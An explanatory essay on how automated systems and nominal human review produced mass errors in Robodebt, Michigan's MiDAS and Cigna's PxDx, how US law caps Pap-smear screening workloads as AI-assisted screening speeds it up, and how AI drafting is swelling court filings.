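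The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each.

#### Why the tribunal rulings did not stop it

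People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous decisions by the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. Each first-tier decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish it. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which did publish its decisions, but that would have risked a public ruling against the whole method, so it accepted the individual losses and kept sending letters.

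Madeleine Masterton, one of the people billed, went to the Federal Court in 2019 instead of using the department's complaints process because she wanted to prove on a larger scale that the scheme was unlawful. She got her debt wiped, but told the later inquiry she still did not know how or why the department had raised it. In November 2019 the government announced it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

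Cancelling all these debts was a legal remedy, so the cancellations cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Some of the people billed had probably been overpaid, but nobody went back through hundreds of thousands of fortnightly records to find out how many.

#### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Prime Minister Albanese, quotes the commission's conclusion that the scheme had "traumatised" people "on the off-chance they might owe money". The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after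 receiving debt notices.

Officials had noticed the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes how the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, repeatedly warned in January and February 2015 that the law might have to change. Scott Morrison, then the minister, signed a document on 20 February that mentioned the same possibility. But the Commission found that the proposal later put to Cabinet was misleading. Reviewing the rule once, before any letters went out, could have prevented most of the false debts and would have taken far less work than checking hundreds of thousands of letters.

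### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which cost $47 million, went into use in October 2013. Until August 2015, it identified possible fraud by unemployment claimants and, in most cases, also assessed the penalty without any decision by staff. Northern Express reports that Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, was billed almost $9,000 and later exonerated.

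It is hard to tell how much the number of fraud findings rose. MIRS News Service, which covers Michigan politics, reports that the unemployment agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. That growth is consistent with a steep rise in findings, but it is only indirect evidence.

Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the roughly 68,000 fraud findings, or about 7%. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), state auditors found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give the accused proper notice, so people could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal usually won, as the decisions upheld only 8% of the contested fraud findings. But people with good evidence are more likely to appeal, so the findings that were not appealed may have been more accurate.

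#### The state's re-examination

Michigan therefore took the unusual step of re-examining the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. An early review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and Congressman Sander Levin called for the state to check the rest. The final results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

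| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

This is the best evidence from the three systems on what a human check contributes. Fraud findings that had gone to an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as those that had not, but 44% of them were still wrong, which is a very poor result.

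The investigators may have done better than that figure suggests, because even a good check lets through many mistakes when most of the incoming accusations are false. Suppose that 85 of every 100 people referred to an investigator were innocent, the same share as in the automated findings, and that the investigators confirmed all 15 real frauds. For 44% of the confirmed findings to be wrong, they must also have confirmed findings against about 12 innocent people and cleared the other 73. They would then have caught 86% of the false accusations, a better detection rate than the two-reviewer office achieves with half an hour per item.

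But the investigators may have cleared hardly anyone. The state did not choose their cases at random, so those cases could have been stronger from the start. The 2017 reviewers may also have been reluctant to overrule colleagues, which would lower the reversal rate without making the original findings more accurate. The published figures cover only confirmed fraud findings, not any cases the investigators dismissed, so we can't tell which explanation matters most.

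The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", more than the 22,589 that went to an investigator according to the final review. Some of the 28,000 may have ended up in the automated group, perhaps because a staff member had handled the case without really deciding it.

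#### What was wrong with the findings

Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Intent distinguishes fraud from a mistake on a form. Matching wage records cannot establish intent, whereas investigators could at least ask the person what had happened.

In other cases the software had wrong or missing information. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. This resembles income averaging, which used years and fortnights instead of quarters and weeks. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the Detroit Free Press also obtained records of a major fault in importing data, which often left the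 system without information it needed to identify fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left these decisions to trained staff. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the federal lawsuit settlement that made the change binding. The state refunded more than $20.8 million, partly from the fund that held the penalties, and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022. Claimants had gone without the money for years. According to Bridge Michigan, the state also chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement system for $78 million.

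### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it for medical reasons. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna's doctors did this for some common tests and treatments. Software compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that are not on Cigna's list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

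Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the same period. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Before PxDx, Cigna paid many of these bills. A normal denial needed a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which was as much as many of the tests cost. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for one type of nerve test without looking at the file. Its staff calculated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Careful review would have cost more than it saved, so Cigna's realistic alternative to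 a quick denial was to pay the bill.

Expensive review had therefore protected patients, because Cigna paid when checking was not worth the money. PxDx removed that protection by making denials cheap.

#### Appeals and the missing error rate

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, patients would have appealed about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials, and nobody would know whether the other 285,000 were correct. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, described the financial logic: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" That logic resembles Lemley's case for light patent examination, but a company fighting a valuable patent can afford lawyers, while a patient with a bill for a few hundred dollars may just pay it.

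Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a congressional committee, said that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older Americans in a public programme) appealed 20% of denials and that about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. These figures, reported in Becker's *Insurance commissioners eye Cigna following report of physicians denying claims*, are not an error rate for PxDx, because they come from a different kind of insurance and the 80% covers only denials that patients appealed. Her committee asked Cigna for the number of PxDx denials, appeals and reversals, according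 to ProPublica. Re-examining a random sample of denials with the full patient file would give better evidence than those counts.

#### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes much of the ProPublica report, calling it "biased and incomplete". It describes PxDx as simple matching of billing codes, which speeds up payment when the codes are right and lets doctors resubmit a claim when they are wrong. PxDx covers about 50 common, low-cost services, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Cigna also says that PxDx is not AI or an algorithm, that it never denies anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

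In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their cases, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors see the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the process, said that it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny.

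Fast review does no harm if a wrong code is enough to refuse payment, because a doctor who spent an hour on the claim would reach the same answer. But Cigna's letter told van Terheyden that his test was not "medically necessary", which is a judgment about a patient. His records contained a good reason for the test, and a doctor who sees only codes has little chance of finding one.

#### The lawsuits in 2026

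Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023. Their health plans promise a decision by a medical director, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system and signed the denials. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide so long as a medical director "pushes the button". He also let the members pursue a claim under a California law that allows only a licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

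At this stage a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding on whether doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim. He dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the process because they had not answered Cigna's evidence that PxDx did not handle their claims.

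Only two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, some of which may eventually show how long its doctors spent on reviews and how often they disagreed with the software. The trial date was November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

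### Bad rules, high volume and signatures

One way to tell a bad rule from a rushed review is to ask whether a careful person with plenty of time would have made the same mistake under the same rule. In Robodebt they would have, because anyone who had to divide yearly income by 26 would have billed the worker with uneven income for $5,525. Hiring more staff would have helped only if they could also ask for pay records and ignore the average. In Michigan, missing data and the failure to consider intent would also have misled a careful person who couldn't contact the claimant. Nobody outside Cigna can say how many PxDx denials were mistaken, let alone why.

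High volume made the mistakes harder to see from outside the agencies, because tribunals and appeal judges saw a few cases at a time and most people never appealed. But volume doesn't explain why the agencies themselves failed to notice. If 85% of fraud findings are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain about 17 mistakes. Michigan issued findings for 22 months, and a few people could have checked a sample that size in a week.

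A lack of human review is easier to deal with than nominal review, because an agency or court can see that nobody made the decision. Michigan could end its automatic findings with a rule that trained staff must decide. The same rule might not change anything at Cigna, where doctors already sign off. Drozd's ruling covers the extreme case in which a doctor only pushes a button, but it does not define how much attention is enough. A minimum time per claim would be easy to enforce, but a doctor could wait it out without reading anything.

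A better test is whether reviewers ever disagree with the software, and whether they do so in the right cases. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards that tracked how fast they cleared PxDx cases. It could measure how many wrong denials the doctors catch by planting some among the cases. At 50 signatures in ten seconds, they presumably catch almost none.

Newer systems raise the same questions. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the Cigna case alongside lawsuits against two other insurers, UnitedHealth and Humana. Georgetown Law, which tracks health litigation, describes the concern in the UnitedHealth case as the improper use of AI to decide coverage while ignoring the judgment of the patients' own doctors. The court in that case was still setting a schedule in March 2026. A prediction about an individual patient, unlike a list of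 billing codes, may be impossible to check against a published rule, so a reviewer would have to read the medical file to know whether the prediction was wrong.

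## Cervical smear screening: a legal limit on slides per day

For more than 30 years, US federal law has limited how many slides one person may examine for abnormal cells in a day. Lawmakers were mainly concerned about the cervical smear, or Pap test, after women died of cancers that hurried laboratories had missed. Few reviewers have such a clear limit on how much they can check, and researchers have tested what happens as people approach it.

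### What a cytotechnologist does

A doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix and sends them to a laboratory on a glass slide or in a vial of liquid. A *cytotechnologist*, or screener, then searches the slide for cells that look abnormal. *Making the Pap Smear into the 'Right Tool' for the Job* (Casper and Clarke, 1998), a history of the test, reports that a slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells and quotes an expert who thought a careful reading took at least five minutes.

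A pathologist also examines any slide the screener finds abnormal. The laboratory usually reports the rest as negative without another review, so a second person checks the screener's false alarms but hardly any of the misses.

Most slides are normal. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) reports that about 10% of slides at a laboratory in Indianapolis had some abnormality, and fewer than 1% had a high-grade lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer. People miss more of what they rarely see, as Evans and colleagues found with mammograms. Attention also drifts. Ruth Graham, who wrote about running these laboratories in the 1950s, warned that a technician can keep moving the slide while thinking of something else and never really see the cells.

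### The "Pap mills" and the 1988 law

In the 1980s some laboratories, which critics called "Pap mills", offered cut-rate Pap tests. Their screeners often read 200 or more slides a day, according to Casper and Clarke, although a professional society recommended no more than 90. Many earned a fee per slide, and some took slides home. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich exposed faulty laboratory testing in a Wall Street Journal series that won a Pulitzer Prize. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA).

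California already had a limit, and it didn't work well. Laboratories could not ask a screener to read more than 75 slides a day, but screeners could volunteer to read more. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reports that many laboratories got around the law by paying per slide. Other screeners took a second job. The president of the state screeners' association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area had two screening jobs and read 150 to 250 slides a day.

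### The current rule

The federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, closes both loopholes. According to the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work. They must also spread 100 slides over at least eight hours. People who spend less time at the microscope get a smaller allowance:

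maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 / 8

Someone who screens for four hours may therefore read up to 50 slides. At the full rate, with no breaks, each slide gets 4.8 minutes, slightly less than the five minutes that Casper and Clarke's expert considered necessary.

The supervisor must also set a personal maximum for each screener, based on measured performance, and reassess it at least every six months. One measure is how often the supervisor agrees with the screener about abnormal slides. Another is the result of rechecking 10% of the cases the screener called negative. The laboratory chooses these cases partly at random and partly from women at higher risk, and must finish rechecking them before it reports the results.

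When a woman is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any of her negative slides that it still has from the previous five years, to find errors it missed. A benefits agency would be doing something similar if it reopened old approvals whenever a new case revealed a problem.

Setting a personal limit from the 10% check is difficult because it finds so few missed abnormalities. Suppose a screener reads 8,000 slides in six months and misses 40 of the 800 abnormal ones, or 5%. About four of the missed slides will be in the 10% sample. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that re-screeners catch only 30% of missed abnormalities, so the supervisor would learn of about one. A screener who missed twice as many would have about two on record, and chance could easily produce that difference. Choosing higher-risk women for the sample helps a little.

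This may be one reason few supervisors seem to have used their power to set lower limits. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), Robert Bredt, who oversaw laboratory inspections for the College of American Pathologists, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the original limits had no scientific backing either.

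### Imaging systems and half slides

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or *fields of view*, for the screener to inspect. The screener can report a negative result if all 22 look normal, but must examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. Because this is usually faster than examining every slide in full, the FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day. A competing system, FocalPoint GS, shows ten fields and received a limit of 170.

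No screener in the ThinPrep trial kept up a pace of 200 slides a day for a full eight hours. In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, a presentation to government advisers, Elsheikh (2012) explains that the trial scaled up results from shorter sessions to an eight-hour day. The highest average, 230 slides a day, came from someone who screened for 4.2 hours a day and so read about 120.

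At 200 slides in eight hours, each slide gets 144 seconds. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the laboratory's computer take 91 of them. That leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count a slide that a screener had examined both ways. In July 2010 the FDA settled the question:

| How the screener examined the slide | Counts as |
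| --- | --- |
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slides |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

The total may not exceed 100 in a full day. If a share f of the slides needs a full examination after the screener has checked the fields, the screener may read up to 100/(0.5 + f) slides a day. That is 200 slides if none need a full examination and about 143 if a fifth do.

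Bredt said some people in the field objected that this penalises screeners for finding abnormalities. A full examination takes longer, so it reasonably uses more of the allowance. But a screener near the limit can read three slides by fields alone in place of one examined both ways, which gives them another reason not to look further when a field is only slightly suspicious.

### What happened when screeners sped up

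Elsheikh and colleagues asked three screeners at the Indianapolis laboratory to work at their usual pace for three weeks. For the next three weeks the screeners went as fast as they felt was safe, and for the last two they aimed to go about 15% faster still. Colleagues re-screened every slide. A second study, led by Levi, followed the same plan with three screeners using FocalPoint.

| Average for three screeners | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, last phase | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, last phase |
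| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

In the ThinPrep study, the share of abnormal slides that screeners missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, so measured sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from about 96% to 93%. The true sensitivities were probably lower, since re-screeners also miss some abnormal slides.

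The screeners had become less willing to call a slide abnormal. Among the slides they still reported as mildly abnormal, the share that tested positive for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%, as one would expect if they had stopped reporting the most doubtful cases. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts the same kind of shift when reviewers have less time.

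In interviews after the study, the screeners described how they had saved time. They had stopped glancing outside the 22 fields and ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Two used timers to keep up their pace. The screeners no longer discussed difficult cases with colleagues, and sometimes could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. Although the researchers had told them the higher numbers were not a quota, they treated them as one, and they felt guilty about thinking less about the patients.

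#### How far to trust the results

The two studies had only six screeners in total, whom the researchers had chosen as good performers. Elsheikh also co-wrote the FocalPoint study, so that study is not an independent replication. The screeners did not return to their usual pace at the end of either study, so neither shows whether their accuracy would have recovered. They read different women's slides in each phase, and the ThinPrep screeners knew that colleagues would check everything, which may have made them less careful.

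The ThinPrep study had few misses, 11 slides at the usual pace and 21 in the last phase, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues tripled both numbers to allow for misses that the re-screeners had overlooked, which brought the p-value below 0.01, but this adds no evidence because nobody observed the extra misses.

The paper's counts of abnormal slides are also inconsistent. The three screeners' separate results for the last phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%. For the combined results, the paper reports 300 abnormal slides, which would be 9.7%, but gives the rate as 8.3%. A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% is still unlikely to be chance, but a fall to 9.7% could well be.

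Researchers also define a miss differently. The ThinPrep study counted any missed abnormality, while the FocalPoint study counted only clearer ones. Both relied on re-screening by people, who also make mistakes. The two studies' miss rates are therefore not comparable.

Even so, accuracy probably fell. The screeners described cutting corners, and the share of slides reported as abnormal fell by about a third in the FocalPoint study. Elsheikh also cites a comparison by Andrew Renshaw, a co-author of the ThinPrep study. It found that imaging systems helped screeners detect more high-grade lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not at higher workloads.

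The legal limit would not have prevented the decline, because the ThinPrep screeners were on average just within it when the decline appeared. Their 118.5 slides count as about 83 by the FDA's method, and the regulation allows 84 for the 6.7 hours a day they screened. At their usual pace, they read the equivalent of 66 slides when the regulation allowed 91.

In September 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended a lower limit. It said a laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, which equals 100 actual slides if a fifth need a full examination. They should screen for at most seven hours a day, with proper breaks, and fully examine at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher. The last recommendation directly addresses the hurried screeners' failure to fully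 examine enough slides, which a limit on the number of slides can't do. Other professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but the federal maximum is still 100.

### Whether the maximum became a target

Under the regulation, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", and Hologic (2021), which makes the ThinPrep system, repeats the warning in its instructions. Moriarty had heard rumours of owners telling staff to finish 200 slides before going home, but she knew of nobody who did this.

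The available figures suggest that most laboratories stayed below the limit. Elsheikh presents a 2010 survey of 31 laboratories with 312 screeners who used imaging systems. No hospital laboratory averaged more than 100 slides a day, and 88% of the others averaged 120 or fewer. These figures count actual slides, and the law would usually have allowed more. But hardly any large commercial laboratories took part, and they seem the most likely to treat the maximum as a target.

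A rough national calculation also suggests that the country as a whole had enough screeners to stay within the limit, even if some laboratories did not. The survey covered about 5% of American screeners, which implies a total of about 6,200. They handled some 55 million Pap tests a year, or roughly 8,900 each, which is fewer than 40 per working day. Many also examined other specimens or worked part-time, so this was not their pace at the microscope.

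Compliance is hard to judge because many laboratories kept poor records. Bredt had never seen a laboratory discover for itself that someone had exceeded the limit. He found violations with a calculator, usually where the laboratory had checked the daily total but forgotten to adjust it for the hours worked. Gill (2012), in a comment to the same government advisers, complained that laboratories measured screening time in different ways, often to the patient's disadvantage. When an inspector finds that someone exceeded the limit, the laboratory has to re-screen all the slides that person read that day.

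### What the limit cost and what it achieved

The law came when screeners were already scarce. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 20% of California's screening jobs were vacant in 1988 and that only nine students in the state were training for them. Full-time pay started at roughly $14,000 to $26,000 a year. With each screener reading fewer slides, laboratories had to hire more people or take longer to return results. The president of one laboratory also worried that a flat limit would hurt slower screeners, because employers would prefer people who could reliably read the maximum.

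Opponents argued that stricter rules would make the test more expensive, so the women most at risk would go without it, according to *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992). This is a serious objection, because going without a test can be worse than having one read in a hurry. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) reports that three professional societies opposed the law. Cytologists wanted the government to make laboratories seek accreditation instead, and argued that none of the Pap mills responsible for the errors had been accredited.

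Doctors and patients probably bore some of the cost through higher prices. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reported that by 1990 doctors were becoming willing to pay more for accuracy, and that many in the industry saw automation as the only solution to the staff shortage. There is no good estimate of how much delay the limit itself caused.

The benefit of the limit is just as hard to isolate. Moriarty considers workload limits one of the main reasons quality improved after 1988, and much more effective than testing screeners' skills. But the same law also introduced re-screening and closer inspection. According to the CDC, regulators closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994 as a threat to public health. Removing the worst laboratories could have improved average quality without any limit on slides.

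Later results are fairly reassuring. Raab, Grzybicki and Zarbo (2007), in *Frequency and outcome of cervical cancer prevention failures in the United States*, found that Pap tests and later biopsies disagreed in only 0.3% of cases. However, women with a negative Pap test seldom have a biopsy, so this comparison would overlook many misses. Some misses are also not the screener's error, because the sample never contained the abnormal cells.

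### AI-assisted screening in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems replace the microscope with a screen. In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which photographs the whole slide and uses AI to select a gallery of suspicious cells. The screener must look at the whole gallery, because the images are in no order of importance, and can look at any other part of the slide. According to the software consultancy Innolitics, it was still the only authorised device of its kind in June 2026.

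Hologic's instructions for users, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), describe a trial with 1,994 slides at four laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams, each with a screener and a pathologist, read the laboratory's slides by hand, then with the older imaging system, then with AI, with at least two weeks between readings. A panel of experts provided the reference diagnosis.

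| | By hand | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-grade lesions or cancer correctly identified | 74.0% | 81.5% |
| Other slides correctly classed as less serious | 97.2% | 94.8% |

With AI, the teams found more of the dangerous cases but raised more false alarms. Results varied widely between laboratories. For lesions of low grade or worse, sensitivity rose from 73% to 90% at one laboratory but fell from 93% to 86% at another. The panel diagnosed about 36% of the trial's readable slides as abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, so the trial provides little evidence of how well people using the system catch rare lesions in a normal day's work.

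The new system is also much faster. In a 2025 study listed on Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System* page, Murphy and colleagues found that reviewing a slide took an average of 70 seconds, compared with 138 seconds on the older imaging system, with similar agreement with the final diagnosis. At 70 seconds each, a person could in theory review about 400 slides in eight hours. This estimate ignores breaks and fatigue, and is the kind of extrapolation Elsheikh criticised.

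The federal regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions when they use automated screening devices. Under Hologic's instructions, each laboratory's supervisor sets individual limits for the AI system. Supervisors would need good measurements of each person's accuracy at the new speed, which the 10% check can hardly provide. Planting known abnormal slides in the ordinary workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, would give them more information.

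American laboratories may need such speed less than they once did, because Pap testing has declined since the 1990s as testing for human papillomavirus has spread, according to Dark Daily, a laboratory trade publication. MLO's *Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System gains expanded CE marking* (2025) reports that Hologic gained European approval in November 2025 to use the system for tissue samples as well as cells.

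New York, one of the states with stricter rules, lets a screener examine up to 80 cervical slides a day, or 96 with experience, a good record and the laboratory director's written approval. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to the federal 100 and dropping the separate approval. Laboratories would still have to set each screener's limit by measured performance, but a screener would no longer need a proven record to go above 80.

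## Courts receiving filings written with AI

A court generally has to accept any lawsuit that meets its filing rules, whereas a laboratory can limit how many slides its screeners read. Until recently, many people without lawyers didn't sue because legal documents were too hard to write. AI chatbots remove much of that difficulty, whether the claim is good or bad.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

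American courts call people who represent themselves *pro se* litigants. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, pro se cases made up about 11% of the total. The share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, and the yearly number rose from an average of about 23,200 to 41,490.

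Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was largest in fields such as civil rights, foreclosure and consumer credit, where much of the early work is setting out the facts in the right form. There was little change in patent and securities cases, which need long specialist work.

Cases also generated more *docket entries*, the court's records of each motion, response, order and scheduling notice. By spring 2025, a pro se case averaged 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. With nearly twice as many cases, that came to 158% more entries per court. Entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, so lawyers may be using AI to write more too.

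These figures overstate the extra work for judges. A one-line notice counts as much as a long motion, and pro se cases are still a minority. Total civil filings in 2025 were only about 14% above their earlier average.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

Shah and Levy used a commercial AI detector called Pangram to test 1,600 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, with 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers and too few from people representing themselves, because it comes from a public archive that relies mostly on legal professionals and journalists to upload documents.

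Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only pro se complaints, 12,842 in total. AI-written text tends to have sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and a high frequency of certain words. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on these three features and set a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. Among complaints written without a court form, about 14% showed signs of AI after Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share that would have crossed the threshold anyway. This method misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

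Neither study proves that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations, including growing household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue companies on the public's behalf. It also points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

The debt explanation fits poorly. People who fall behind on debts mostly get sued, so more debt trouble should have meant more cases with pro se defendants, but the number of those cases fell slightly. The retreat of the agencies may well have added lawsuits in 2025, but the pro se share had already climbed by September 2024, before the change of administration. AI probably explains a large part of the rise, though exactly how much is unknown.

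Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how researchers set up the detector. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated detectors on filings in which judges had found citations to nonexistent cases, a near-certain sign of AI use. They then estimated how many complaints were more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

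By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints that were AI-assisted rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. San Francisco's share was also above a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) reports that the share among people without lawyers in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. These figures exclude debt collection cases.

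### Employment tribunals in Britain

Britain's employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers, have a more serious backlog. Individual claims rose by 39% in the year to March 2026, while the tribunals completed 12% fewer than the year before, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026). At the end of June, 70,000 individual claims were open, 51% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

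The evidence that AI is responsible is mainly what judges and lawyers report seeing. When a member of the House of Lords asked about it in early 2026, the government's reply relied on reports from "stakeholders" (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Tribunals Service*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice has suspended its yearly figures on representation while it moves data between computer systems, so official statistics cannot show whether more claimants lack lawyers.

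Some of the pressure on courts has causes other than AI. The Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025) record that discrimination and whistleblowing claims, which take longer, grew from about 30% to 60% of claims over 10 to 15 years. The tribunals were also trying to fill 36 full-time judge vacancies. Easier drafting does not increase filings everywhere. In the year to spring 2026, immigration appeals fell by 21% while benefit appeals rose by 55%.

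AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the rise in applications for *interim relief*, a temporary order that an employer take back a dismissed worker or keep paying their wages. Workers can apply if they claim they were dismissed for certain reasons. Employment tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year nationally and now receive about 20 a month in each regional office, according to 42BR's *Judges warn that AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up* (2026). Across the ten regions of England and Wales, that would be about 2,400 a year. The judges attribute the rise only partly to AI, according to *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026).

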